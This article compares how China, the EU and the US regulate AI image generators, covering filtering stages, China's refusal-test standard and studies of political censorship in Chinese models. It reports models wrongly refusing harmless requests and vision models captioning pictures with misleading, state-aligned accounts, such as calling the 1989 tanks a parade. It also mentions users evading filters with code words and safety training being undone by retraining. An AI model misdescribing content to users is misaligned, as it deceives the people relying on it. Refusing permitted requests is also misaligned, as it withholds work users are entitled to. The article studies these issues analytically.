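# Content rules for AI image generators in China, the European Union and the United States

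## How an image generator is controlled and whose law reaches it

An AI image generator is a service or model that makes or edits pictures from a written request, an uploaded picture or both. Developers train these models on very large collections of captioned images, and the results can pass for photographs, even when they show events that never happened or real people in places they never visited. Content rules determine which pictures a generator will make. Governments and standards bodies write some of these rules, and the companies that run the generators write many more.

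A company that offers one generator worldwide is subject to three different bodies of law. China's government lists content that no service may produce and requires checks before a service opens to the public. The European Union treats a generator mainly as a product, adds separate duties for online platforms, and leaves most decisions about what speech is illegal to its member states. In the United States, the First Amendment protects most pictures from government bans, so many of the limits on generators come from state laws and company policy.

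### The stages of control

Developers can first limit what an image generator produces when they select its training data. A model trained on few images of nude bodies draws them badly, so many developers remove sexual images from the data. The model can still produce unwanted images by combining things it learned separately, and a filter can remove more than its designers intended. OpenAI found in 2022 that its filter for DALL·E 2, an early generator, had disproportionately removed pictures of women. In China, the central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) already apply at this stage. They require lawful sources for training data, and consent or another legal ground where the data include personal information.

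The developer can also train the model to avoid certain subjects, or alter its parameters (the learned numbers that determine its output) so that a name or concept no longer produces a recognisable picture. Anyone with a copy of the model can often undo this with some more training.

A running service also has controls outside the model. Many services first pass the request to a language model, which rewrites it into a longer description for the image generator. OpenAI built DALL·E 3 this way in 2023. Rewriting improves the pictures and lets the company remove a politician's name or add clothing to a figure, sometimes without showing the user the changed text.

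A filter on the request looks for forbidden words or, in better versions, uses a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) to judge what the user wants. It uses little computing power because it runs before the image is generated. It misses slang, misspellings and less common languages, and it also blocks harmless requests, such as one for an illustration for a breast cancer leaflet, an error engineers call over-refusal.

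After the generator makes an image, a classifier scores it for nudity, gore or a known face. This catches such content even when the request sounded innocent. No classifier can determine from the pixels whether the person shown gave consent or whether the user needs the picture for a news report.

The Chinese central government's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022) require a service to review both the user's request and the generated result, by software or by hand, and to maintain a database of characteristics that identify illegal and "negative" content.

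An image that gets past the earlier controls can only be removed after publication, when a platform finds it or receives a complaint. Removal protects the person in the picture less than the earlier controls do, because copies may already be elsewhere. The Interim Measures connect removal to the earlier stages by requiring a provider that discovers illegal content to stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the model through further training and report to the authorities.

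A downloaded copy of an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download and run, keeps the effects of data filtering and training. The rewriting step, the request filter and the image classifier remain on the developer's servers, so the copy lacks them unless whoever hosts it installs their own. A regulator who wants to hold someone responsible for missing filters therefore has to look at the host as well as the developer. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which bans certain tools for making sexual images of people without their consent, accordingly refers to a system's design, training, user-facing functions and safeguards.

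### Statutes, standards and company policy

A statute or government regulation binds the company, and an authority or court can punish a breach. A technical standard describes how to do something, such as test a generator or place a mark in a file. Company policy binds users by contract, and the company can usually change it at short notice. People often don't distinguish between the three ("you can't generate that in Europe"), which makes it hard to know who could change the rule.

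Law, technical standards and company policy are more clearly separated in some places than in others. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China*, a law firm's survey, lists China's labelling standard as mandatory and its standard on basic security requirements, GB/T 45654-2025, as recommended. The recommended standard also gives guidance on completing the government filing, so a company that ignores it takes a real risk even though no statute requires compliance. China also makes part of company policy compulsory, because the Deep Synthesis Provisions require a service to draft and publish management rules for its users.

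The EU's approach falls somewhere between those of China and the United States. The AI Act requires AI-generated images to be marked, and a voluntary code of practice gives companies one way to comply. More than 180 organisations had signed the code by early August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Only the company's own policy applies to most pictures that an American user requests from an American company.

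### China: a list of forbidden content and a filing before launch

China has no single AI law. DLA Piper reports that the State Council's legislative plan of May 2026 calls for faster work on comprehensive legislation but sets no timetable. For now, image generators are subject to several sets of regulations, which government departments issued under broader statutes such as the Cybersecurity Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. The Deep Synthesis Provisions and the Interim Measures govern content and the launch of generators, and separate measures on labelling AI-made content have applied since 1 September 2025.

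The Deep Synthesis Provisions, in force since 10 January 2023, cover online services that use generative or synthetic algorithms to create text, images, audio or video. They apply to face swapping and plain image enhancement, whether or not the result deceives anyone. The Interim Measures, in force since 15 August 2023, cover generative AI services offered to the public. Article 4 of the Interim Measures bans content involving incitement to subvert the state or overturn the socialist system, harm to the nation's image, separatism, terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence, obscenity, or "fake and harmful information". Providers must also uphold the Core Socialist Values, the Communist Party's official set of public values, and respect other people's rights in their image, reputation and privacy.

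China's Interim Measures apply to services that reach the public in mainland China. Supplying a model to other businesses through a programming interface counts as providing a service. The Measures do not cover a company or university that develops a model but does not offer it to the mainland public. If a service from abroad breaks the rules, Article 20 provides for "technical measures and other necessary measures", which can mean blocking it.

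Before launch, a service with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" must carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities. The phrase is vague, but a general image generator whose users can share its pictures is an obvious candidate. Tools that edit faces or voices need a security assessment in any case, as do tools that generate scenes which might involve national security or the nation's image. DLA Piper advises that a company may first have to pass assessments by the authorities themselves, so filing resembles getting a licence more than submitting a form.

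An app that calls someone else's filed model can take a lighter route and register with the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. The CAC's public notice of 20 November, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), listed totals of 1,245 filed services and 955 registered applications by the end of October. The totals at the end of 2025 were 748 and 435, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Every launched application must display the name of the model it uses and the filing or registration number. Foreign firms go through the same process. Apple completed a filing that extends its AI service to tablets and laptops, according to a headline of 9 November in Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026).

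The CAC coordinates enforcement and shares it with the telecommunications and police authorities. The Deep Synthesis Provisions require app stores to verify a service's assessment and filing before listing it. A service must also verify users' real identities, for example through a phone number, before letting them publish. Penalties range from warnings to suspension of the service. Bird & Bird's *China TMT* reported that in November 2025 the CAC summoned the operators of a batch of apps that had failed to label AI-made content, ordered some to fix the problem and had others removed from app stores.

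### The European Union: product rules, platform duties and national law

The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its transparency rules have applied since 2 August 2026. Most of the Act's duties depend on whether a company is a provider or a deployer. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority for anything other than personal, non-professional activity.

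The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain who counts as a deployer in harder cases. An advertising agency that makes an AI image for a campaign is a deployer. Its individual designers are not, nor is a client who commissions the advertisement and leaves the agency to decide whether and how to use AI. A company that builds its own generator and publishes deepfakes with it is both a provider and a deployer. A private person who makes a deepfake and posts it on social media has no deployer duties, although other law still applies. The guidelines do not bind courts, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can give a final interpretation.

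*Article 2* of the EU AI Act covers providers that place a system on the Union market, wherever they are established, and also providers and deployers outside the Union when people use the system's output inside it. The European Commission reads the last part more narrowly than its literal wording, which would cover almost every generator in the world. In the Commission's view, incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised use in the EU should not by itself bring a foreign provider under the Act if it has not put its system on the EU market. The Act is more likely to apply to a foreign company that posts a deepfake on the open internet, because the Commission treats that as foreseeable distribution in the Union.

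"Deepfake" has a wider meaning in EU law than in ordinary speech. *Article 3*, on the European Commission's website, defines it as an image, audio or video that AI has generated or manipulated, that resembles "existing persons, objects, places, entities or events", and that would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful. A realistic picture of the Brandenburg Gate on fire therefore qualifies, even if nobody is in it. An obvious cartoon of a chancellor is excluded because it would not appear authentic. The definition does not require an intention to deceive.

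The definition leaves some gaps. "A person" could mean an attentive adult or a child scrolling on a phone, and on a literal reading, a portrait of someone who does not exist resembles no existing person. *What constitutes a Deep Fake?* (2024), a legal and technical analysis, concluded that unclear provisions make the transparency duties difficult to follow and that the exceptions could be too broad or too limited. It appeared before the Commission issued its guidelines, which cannot change the definition.

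The Act also distinguishes a model from the system around it. As a rule of thumb, a text-to-image model counts as a general-purpose AI model if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The European Commission's *General FAQ* on such models adds that a model above that threshold may not count if it lacks generality, and one below it may still count. The provider of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. These duties mostly concern disclosure, while the duties that affect individual pictures, such as marking them, apply to the system.

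Platforms come under a different law, the Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022. A hosting service, which stores what its users upload, is not liable for an illegal picture it does not know about, but it must act quickly once it knows. It must give people a way to report illegal content, and it must tell users why it removed their pictures. Very large online platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must also assess each year how their service contributes to illegal content, harm to fundamental rights and risks to elections, and reduce those risks. The Commission supervises these platforms and can fine them up to 6 per cent of worldwide turnover.

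Under the DSA, other EU law and the law of each member state determine which pictures are illegal, so a picture that is a crime to publish in Germany may be lawful in Denmark. The European Commission points out that marking an image properly does not make it lawful.

According to the European Commission, its AI Office enforces the AI Act's bans and transparency duties for systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model, and for systems built into very large platforms and search engines. National authorities handle the other commercial cases. The Commission therefore supervises a generator inside a large social network under both laws, while a national authority supervises a small independent app. Fines can reach 15 million euros or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover for breaches of the transparency duties, and 35 million euros or 7 per cent for prohibited practices.

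### The United States: protected speech, Section 230 and the states

American law has no filing requirement for image generators and no general federal list of forbidden pictures. The First Amendment bars government at every level from abridging freedom of speech, which includes pictures. It does not bind private companies, so OpenAI or Google may refuse to draw a president even where no legislature could ban the drawing.

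Courts are most suspicious of content-based laws, which apply depending on what a picture shows or communicates. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015) that such laws face strict scrutiny. The government must prove that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it, and few laws pass this test. A ban on misleading AI images of candidates is content-based because an official has to judge an image's message to know whether the ban applies.

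A few categories of speech fall outside this protection, including incitement to imminent lawless action, true threats, obscenity, defamation, fraud, child sexual abuse material and speech that forms part of a crime. Each has a demanding legal test. Falsehood alone is not one of these categories. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals. That decision is a large part of why a legislature cannot simply outlaw deepfakes. It has to tie the ban to something beyond falsehood, such as fraud, a sexual image or damage to an identifiable person.

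In the United States, the Justice Department prosecutes obscenity and child sexual abuse material under federal criminal law, and the Federal Trade Commission acts against unfair or deceptive business practices. Most of the remaining law comes from the states, which have rules on sexual deepfakes, election images and the commercial use of a person's likeness (a recognisable appearance or voice). State attorneys general enforce these rules, and many of the statutes let the injured person sue. A state's law can apply to a company in another state or country that does business with the state's residents, if the state's courts have jurisdiction over the company.

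Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal statute, may block some of those suits. It bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that came from someone else, so a person defamed in a social media post generally sues the author and not the platform. Section 230 does not apply to federal criminal law or intellectual property law.

It is unsettled whether Section 230 covers a picture made by a company's own generator. A company loses the protection for content it is responsible for creating or developing, even in part. It can argue that the user supplied the idea and often the photograph, and that the generator is a neutral tool like a word processor. The argument against protection is that the user typed a sentence and the model produced every pixel. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested during the 2023 argument in *Gonzalez v. Google*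 that AI which generates content goes beyond what the statute protects, and the statute's two original sponsors have taken the same view, but these statements are not rulings. The argument against protection seems the stronger one for a picture made from text alone, and stronger still where the illegal element, such as a nude body, was not in anything the user supplied. A generator that merely brightens an uploaded photograph has a much better claim to protection. The DSA raises a similar question, since its liability shield for hosts also covers only information that a user provided.

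The federal government has also tried to override state AI laws in general. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some federal funding for states with laws the administration considers burdensome. The order also called for a proposal to Congress for a single national framework, but exempted child safety laws from that proposal. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and as of December 2026 no Act of Congress displaces state AI law as a whole. A provider has to treat each state's rules as binding until Congress or a court removes them.

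### A Chinese model, an American host and a customer in Berlin

Suppose a company in Hangzhou develops a text-to-image model and publishes its weights on a public repository under an open-source licence. A company in California downloads the model, runs it on its own servers and sells access under its own brand. It invites customers in the EU, among others, and a customer in Berlin uses the service to make a realistic picture of a German minister.

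The Interim Measures do not govern this picture, because nobody has offered a service to the public in mainland China. If the Hangzhou company also runs an app there, that app needs its own assessment and filing. Choices the company made in the training data or training process to suit Chinese rules may still affect pictures made in Berlin, because their effects remain in the weights, but they impose no legal duties there.

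EU law gives each party a different role.

| Party | Role under the AI Act | Main duties | Owed to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hangzhou developer | Provider of a general-purpose model, if the model meets the criteria | Copyright policy and public summary of training content | Rights holders, the public and the AI Office |
| California host | Provider of the AI system | Machine-readable marks on its images; safeguards against the sexual images that the Act bans | Users, people in or exposed to the images, and the national authority |
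| Berlin customer, acting privately | None | German criminal and civil law; the host's terms of use | The minister and the host |
| Berlin customer, acting for a business | Deployer | The same, and disclosure that the deepfake is AI-made | The minister, the host and the audience |

Under the EU AI Act, a developer that releases a model under a genuinely open-source licence does not have to document it for authorities or for the companies that build on it, or appoint a representative in the EU. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* explains that a licence does not qualify if it allows only non-commercial use or charges larger customers. The developer also loses these exemptions if the model poses systemic risk, which the Act presumes if training took more than 10^25 operations. The marking duty still applies to a complete AI system that is open source. For a model released on its own, the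 European Commission encourages the developer to build in marking but does not require it.

The licence can also shift duties from a developer in Hangzhou to a company in California. Freshfields notes that when a developer supplies a model to a company outside the EU that then sells a system into the EU, the developer generally remains the model's provider. If the developer has clearly excluded use in the EU, the downstream company becomes the provider and must produce the copyright policy and training summary for a model it did not train. A company that fine-tunes a model becomes a model provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, and few come close to that. Even for companies above that threshold, the European Commission limits the duties to documenting the changes made and the new training data.

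The California host could try to stay outside EU law by closing its service to Europe. If the customer then gained access by disguising their location, the Commission's reading of "unauthorised" use would help the host, but the host would still have to show that it never put the service on the EU market. A block that exists only in the terms of use would not show this if the company advertises in German and accepts payment from Berlin.

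The minister can complain to the host or go to a German court, where neither the First Amendment nor Section 230 is a defence. Both matter if the minister wins damages for defamation and tries to collect in California. The SPEECH Act, a federal statute of 2010, forbids American courts to enforce a foreign defamation judgment unless the foreign law protected speech as fully as the First Amendment does or the defendant would also have lost under American law. The judgment must also be consistent with Section 230, so the unsettled question of how that section applies to a company's own generator could decide whether the minister can collect.

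## Political images under Chinese law: what must be refused and how services are tested

Chinese services must refuse to generate many fake pictures of Chinese leaders, and they must test these refusals before opening to the public. In Germany, by contrast, a minister can complain about a comparable picture only after someone has made it. The Chinese law is short and vague, but the accompanying technical standard specifies how many keywords a company needs and how many harmless requests its service may wrongly refuse.

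The political bans in Article 4 of the Interim Measures cover content that incites subversion or separatism, endangers national security, harms the nation's image, or undermines national unity and social stability. Some of these bans concern what a picture urges people to do, but harm to the nation's image depends on how officials expect viewers to react, which a company can't determine by looking at the picture.

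Article 4 also requires providers to uphold the Core Socialist Values, twelve terms that the Communist Party set out in 2012. The values for the country are prosperity, democracy, civility and harmony; those for society are freedom, equality, justice and the rule of law; and those for individuals are patriotism, dedication, integrity and friendliness. An image cannot be tested for a value such as harmony, so the security standard instead lists eight risks under the heading of content that violates the values. These risks repeat Article 4's prohibitions almost item for item. For an engineer, upholding the values mostly means excluding those eight kinds of content.

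Article 1 of the Measures lists the Chinese central government's reasons for the rules: the healthy development of generative AI, national security, the public interest, and the lawful rights of citizens and organisations. *The party's AI* (2025), a report by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, describes the same rules as political control presented as safety. The standard partly supports both accounts. It covers privacy, discrimination and copyright, which most governments regulate, but it requires twice as many blocked words for each political risk as for each kind of discrimination.

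### Leaders, 1989, maps, flags and martyrs

Article 4 names no person, event or symbol, and companies don't publish their lists of blocked words. According to *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*, from the Central European Institute of Asian Studies (CEIAS), the lists most likely include the names of top leaders, the 1989 Tiananmen protests, Xinjiang, Tibet and Taiwan. Both companies and outsiders must partly guess how the article applies to a particular picture.

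No clause forbids drawing Xi Jinping. A respectful portrait seems to break no item on the list, while a caricature could count as harming the nation's image. A company has good reason to block the name altogether, because telling the two apart takes judgement and a mistake could have serious consequences. Users then try substitutes for the name. ASPI describes a user who asked Baidu's chatbot, Ernie Bot, to draw a "yellow bear in a red shirt", an allusion to the jokes that compare Xi to Winnie-the-Pooh. The chatbot ended the conversation at once.

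Pictures of the army's killing of protesters in Beijing in June 1989 are a harder case of the same problem, because people have invented so many visual codes for it. The OECD's *Chinese AI Censorship Erases Tiananmen History* (2025), an incident entry with an AI-written summary, describes leaked documents on filtering online posts. The images to be filtered included a banana and four apples arranged to imitate the photograph of a lone man in front of a column of tanks. A keyword list will not stop a request for a banana and four apples, so a generator that has to catch such images needs a classifier that checks the finished picture. That classifier will sometimes block ordinary pictures of fruit by mistake.

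A generator can break the rules on Taiwan by accident. Separate map regulations require published maps of China to show the official borders, which include Taiwan and China's claims in the South China Sea. Image generators draw maps badly, and leaving out an island is a political error even if the user's request wasn't political. Providers are safest refusing requests for maps of China or inserting an approved map. A flag of the Republic of China, the official name of Taiwan's government, is riskier still if the image presents it as a country's flag.

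China's national flag law punishes people who publicly burn, deface or trample the flag. It is less clear whether the law covers a drawing of a burning flag, but such a drawing could easily count as harm to the nation's image. A 2018 law forbids insulting or defaming "heroes and martyrs", people whom the state honours for dying in its service, and since 2021 serious cases have carried up to three years in prison. A provider that generates a comic picture of a famous dead soldier could therefore be helping to commit a crime, even if the user meant the picture as a joke about history.

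### From the risk list to the question banks

The current standard is GB/T 45654-2025, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), issued by the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China. It took effect on 1 November 2025. Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei, DeepSeek and Kuaishou, whose products it covers, helped to draft it, as did a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. Its predecessor was TC260-003, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), issued by TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards.

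Both texts list 31 risks in five groups. Eight concern the socialist values, nine concern discrimination, five are commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and seven are violations of other people's rights, such as unauthorised use of someone's likeness. The last two are inaccurate and unreliable content in sensitive services such as medical advice. The list was a binding part of the 2024 text. The 2025 text moves it and the test methods to an appendix "for reference", but the main text still defines an acceptable output as one that contains none of the 31 risks.

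The checks begin with the training data. A company must sample each source before and after collecting from it, and must drop any source in which more than 5 per cent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". It then filters what remains. People check a separate sample of at least 4,000 items for each type of data, such as images, and at least 96 per cent must be acceptable. Software checks at least a tenth of the data, of which at least 98 per cent must be acceptable. A company that uses foreign data, which includes material from Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan, must combine it with domestic data in reasonable proportion.

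The company must also keep a keyword library of at least 10,000 entries, including at least 200 for each of the eight political risks and at least 100 for each of the nine kinds of discrimination. These minimums add up to 2,500, so the company decides what the other 7,500 cover. It must update the library at least once a week, so it can regularly add a new nickname or a recent protest.

The company also writes a bank of at least 2,000 test questions intended to draw out bad content. The bank needs at least 50 questions for each political or discrimination risk and at least 20 for every other risk, and the company updates it monthly. The 2025 text adds a requirement that the bank cover each type of output and each language the service offers, so an image generator's bank must include requests for pictures.

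The standard contains no sample questions. Fudan University and the China Electronics Standardisation Institute released an official benchmark in 2024, and ASPI found that its section on socialist values includes questions about how to plan a peaceful demonstration and how citizens can criticise government policy without breaking the law. A chatbot can pass such a question by refusing to answer or by giving a reply the assessor finds acceptable, such as a description of the official complaint channels.

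Two further question banks, each with at least 500 questions, are used to test refusal. The first contains requests that the model must refuse, with at least 20 for each of the 17 political and discrimination risks. The second contains requests that the model must not refuse, with at least 20 on each of China's political system, beliefs, image, culture, customs, ethnic groups, geography, history and heroic martyrs, as well as gender, age, occupation and health.

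After launch, the service must screen what users type and suspend those who keep entering forbidden requests. The 2024 text set the limit at three forbidden requests in a row or five in a day. Under the 2025 text, each company sets its own limit and tells its users what it is. A generator that runs on a phone needs a keyword library on the device to review its output, with updates whenever the phone is online.

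### A generator that passes three tests and fails the fourth

Suppose a company in Shanghai tests a new image generator before filing. It uses the smallest samples the standard allows and gets these results.

| Test | Sample | Pass mark | Result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures free of all 31 risks, judged by people | 1,000 | At least 90% | 928 (92.8%) | Pass |
| Pictures free of all 31 risks, judged by software | 1,000 | At least 90% | 911 (91.1%) | Pass |
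| Requests the generator must refuse | 300 | At least 95% refused | 288 (96%) | Pass |
| Requests the generator must not refuse | 300 | At most 5% refused | 21 (7%) | Fail |

The generator fails the assessment of model output because the standard requires the company to meet every expected result in the group. The engineers find that the words "flag" and "martyr" in the keyword library caused most of the 21 wrong refusals. They delete both words and test again. The generator now refuses only 12 harmless requests (4 per cent), but it refuses just 282 of the forbidden ones (94 per cent), so it passes the fourth test and fails the third. To pass both, the company needs a classifier that judges the whole request.

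The samples are small enough for chance to affect the result. A generator that wrongly refuses 6 per cent of harmless requests would still pass just over a quarter of the time on a random sample of 300 from a large question bank. The company also writes the questions. Under the 2024 text it could run the assessment itself if at least three responsible people, including its legal representative, signed the report. This gave someone senior a personal reason to make the test fair, or at least to make sure the company passed.

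The 90 per cent mark applies to what the model produces before any further processing. Read literally, this means a company can't reach the mark by filtering the output of a model that produces too many forbidden pictures. The mark also allows up to 100 forbidden pictures in every 1,000, while Article 4 allows none. A company that passes still has no defence if a user later obtains a forbidden picture and posts it.

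Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the 2025 standard, says it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given how fast Chinese companies release new models. However, political scientists Pan and Xu cite a Carnegie Endowment account of specialised teams from the internet regulator that audited models with a strong focus on political questions.

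### Why some requests must go through

Without the bank of requests that a generator must not refuse, the easiest way to pass the test would be to refuse everything that mentions China. Such a generator would score perfectly on forbidden requests, but it would also refuse to make pictures that the government wants people to make, such as a teacher's poster of the Long March or a tourist office's picture of Tibetan dancers. The main text of the standard requires a model to refuse requests that are obviously extreme or obviously try to draw out forbidden content, and to answer all others.

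The two refusal banks overlap in subject, so a company can't satisfy both by allowing some topics and forbidding others. For example, official history honours the soldier Huang Jiguang for blocking a machine gun with his body in the Korean War. A generator should draw him charging up a hill but refuse to draw him running away. Both requests contain his name, so a keyword filter will get one of them wrong.

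The harmless bank gives users limited protection. It requires a generator to draw China's history and political system, but does not guarantee that users can get a critical picture of either. CEIAS points out that a model can refuse many harmless requests close to a sensitive topic and still stay below the 5 per cent ceiling, because the bank covers a wide range of subjects and the wrong refusals may cluster in a few. A company that builds a specialised model, such as a generator only for furniture catalogues, may leave history and politics out of the harmless bank, but it must then add them to the requests that the model refuses.

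The bank also measures whether a model refuses, but not whether its answer is accurate. A generator asked for the tanks of June 1989 could produce a cheerful military parade. That picture would do well in every test because it contains no forbidden content and the generator did not refuse. A two-sided test therefore gives developers some reason to prefer a changed answer to a refusal, and image-reading models have moved in that direction.

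### Blocked pictures since 2022

There is little direct evidence of what Chinese image generators refuse. The best-known case is ERNIE-ViLG, which Baidu opened as a public demonstration in August 2022. That September, MIT Technology Review reported that the generator blocked the names of political leaders and requests for Tiananmen Square. It accepted "democracy" and "government" as single words but rejected combinations such as "British government", which has no obvious connection to Chinese politics. The generator appears to have used a keyword filter that produced many false alarms.

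The ERNIE-ViLG blocks came before both the Deep Synthesis Provisions and the Interim Measures. Older internet law already required Baidu to censor its search engine and other services. That law included content rules from 2020, which TC260 still used in 2024 to define illegal and unhealthy information. Article 4 therefore extended an existing duty to a new kind of product, and Baidu would probably have blocked Tiananmen Square without it.

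The yellow bear is a second case of image making, but it is a single anecdote about a chatbot. The larger studies from 2025 and 2026 test text answers or the ability to describe an existing picture, not what ByteDance's Seedream, Alibaba's Qwen-Image, Tencent's Hunyuan or Kuaishou's Kling will draw. Their findings are still relevant to image generators because the same standard covers text and image services, and many image services use a language model to rewrite the user's request. If that model treats a request about Taiwan differently, its rewrite may change the picture. How often this happens is unknown.

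### What chatbots refuse

Pan and Xu made the broadest comparison of text answers in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026). They put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese models and five others, repeating each question in up to 100 separate conversations. The questions drew on events censored on social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Chinese Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused about 60 per cent, DeepSeek 36 per cent, Ernie Bot 32 per cent and ChatGLM 10 per cent. No model from outside China refused more than 2.8 per cent.

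Some answers were worse than a refusal because they were false. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for nuclear weapons technology. DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, possibly because rocks nearby carry an inscription praising Mao. Similar filters would affect image users too. Someone whose request for a holiday poster is refused may never learn which word caused the refusal.

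A high refusal rate could simply mean that a model is cautious about everything. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested this, also with text, by giving four Chinese and four American models 58 pairs of harmful requests, each pairing a political request with a non-political one of similar severity. The gap between Chinese and American refusal rates was 18.4 percentage points wider for the political requests, but a difference of that size could easily arise by chance (p = 0.243), and it disappeared without the two most permissive American models.

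Their second experiment gave a much clearer result. The researchers wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and changed only the cities and the name of the government. In English, the Chinese models refused 86.1 per cent of requests about China, 24.0 per cent of those about a foreign democracy and 28.5 per cent of those about a fictional place. American models also refused more of the requests about China, but far fewer than the Chinese models did. Because the rest of the request stayed the same, general caution can't explain the gap. People testing an image generator will learn more from a pair such as "a petition in Shanghai" and "a petition in Atlanta" than from a long list of sensitive words.

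Chinese models also refused requests for help in mobilising people more often than requests that only expressed an opinion (59.7 per cent against 32.6 per cent). They refused 53.7 per cent of mobilisation requests even when the activity supported the government. Political scientists have found the same pattern in Chinese social media censorship, which tolerates some complaints but suppresses calls to gather. The models were stricter, refusing 42 per cent of requests that criticised a government without organising anyone. If image generators behave the same way, a poster for a patriotic march could be harder to get than a mildly critical cartoon, but nobody has tested this.

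### Where the block sits

A company that wants to use a Chinese model needs to know whether refusals come from the model or from software around it, because only the model's own refusals carry over when the company runs the weights itself. In *InfoOps Bench*, Quelle, Bright and colleagues (2026) could sometimes distinguish the two. Their benchmark asks models to write social media posts, so it too tests text rather than images. As a control, they used 50 factual claims critical of China, such as that the military violently suppressed the 1989 protests, and put each to the models in four wordings. For Kimi K3, the provider's interface returned a content-filter error for 55 of the 200 prompts, which means the filter stopped those requests before the model could answer.

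The same study compared these claims with harmless political ones. DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote the requested post for 96 per cent of the harmless claims and 18 per cent of the China-critical ones. The equivalent rates were 96 and 41 per cent for DeepSeek V4 Pro, and 88 and 24 per cent for Kimi K3. For Z.ai's GLM 5.2, which is also Chinese, they were 99 and 92 per cent, so Chinese origin is a poor guide to how a model will behave. All the prompts were in English and went through OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models, so the results may not match what users of the same companies' apps see in mainland China.

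Filters on the company's own site can also remove an answer after the model has produced it. The China Media Project, a research group that follows Chinese media, asked DeepSeek about the police in Jiangyou, a city where there had been protests. The model began to type an answer, and then the whole text disappeared. An image service with a similar filter could generate a picture and never display it. ASPI's tests suggest that some refusals also come from the model itself. Chinese image-reading models refused more often through hosts based in Singapore than through American ones, but they refused through American hosts too.

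### From refusing to reframing

ASPI's test used 200 sensitive pictures, including photographs of the Hong Kong protests of 2019 and of Falun Gong demonstrations. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used another 200 pictures and measured the answers more closely. It tested nine models with downloadable weights, seven of them Chinese, in Chinese and English, over 21,708 trials. Two AI judges checked each answer for outright refusal and, separately, for "state-aligned framing", meaning that the answer advances the government's account of what the picture shows. Three human experts labelled 200 of the answers as a check.

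Across four generations of Alibaba's Qwen models, this framing rose from 4.8 to 7.2, 21.4 and 33.0 per cent of answers. Refusals fell from 9.0 to 5.4 and 2.0 per cent, then rose to 4.6 per cent. Some answers described the tanks of 1989 as a military parade, a detention centre in Xinjiang as a place for vocational training, and the flag of the Republic of China as "a flag of Taiwan Province". Users notice a refusal and can look elsewhere, but they have no reason to do so when a caption is wrong but confidently worded.

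The trend across generations is only suggestive, because four models are too few for a reliable statistical test and the newer ones were also larger. The difference between Chinese and other models (12.9 against 4.0 per cent) is also uncertain. Both judges found it but disagreed about its size, and it was not statistically significant once the researchers compared whole models and corrected for multiple tests. The evidence for an effect of language is stronger. Every model gave answers framed in the government's favour more often in Chinese (16.0 per cent overall) than in English (5.9 per cent). The judges missed more than half of the cases that the human majority found, so the true rates are probably higher.

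In the same study, naming a subject in words produced this framing far more often than showing its picture (36.5 per cent against 9.8 per cent). Yang and colleagues conclude that the framing comes mainly from what the models learned from text. Image generators start from text, so they may be more prone to it than models that interpret images. An auditor should therefore examine the generated images as well as count refusals.

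### How much of this the rules cause

Pan and Xu caution that their study is observational and does not show that regulation causes the refusals. Chinese models might refuse more because their training data contain less about forbidden subjects, because their customers want something different, or because their developers had fewer resources. The researchers checked these explanations with 30 less sensitive questions, on which the gap between Chinese and other models shrank considerably. They also asked the questions in English, and the Chinese models still refused far more often than the others. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model in the study released before the Interim Measures took effect, refused the least, although its academic origins might also explain that.

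Training data remain a serious alternative explanation. Fortune (2026) describes a study in *Nature* which found that Chinese state media enter the training data of AI models, including American ones, and can influence their answers about China. A model can therefore pick up the government's vocabulary without instruction from a regulator. Liu and colleagues make no causal claim, since their experiment shows that a model treats China differently but not which stage of development caused this.

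The regulator's own reports are more direct evidence that the rules change products. Pan and Xu quote its account of an enforcement campaign that ran from April to July 2025. BaiChuan stopped using questionable data sources, and 360 and DeepInsight Technology improved the models they use to block politically sensitive and pornographic content. The agency has an interest in reporting success, and its account does not show how much of the measured gap comes from such changes. But it does show that companies under official pressure changed their training data and filters, which image generators also have.

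## Political images in the European Union and the United States: elections, satire and banned symbols

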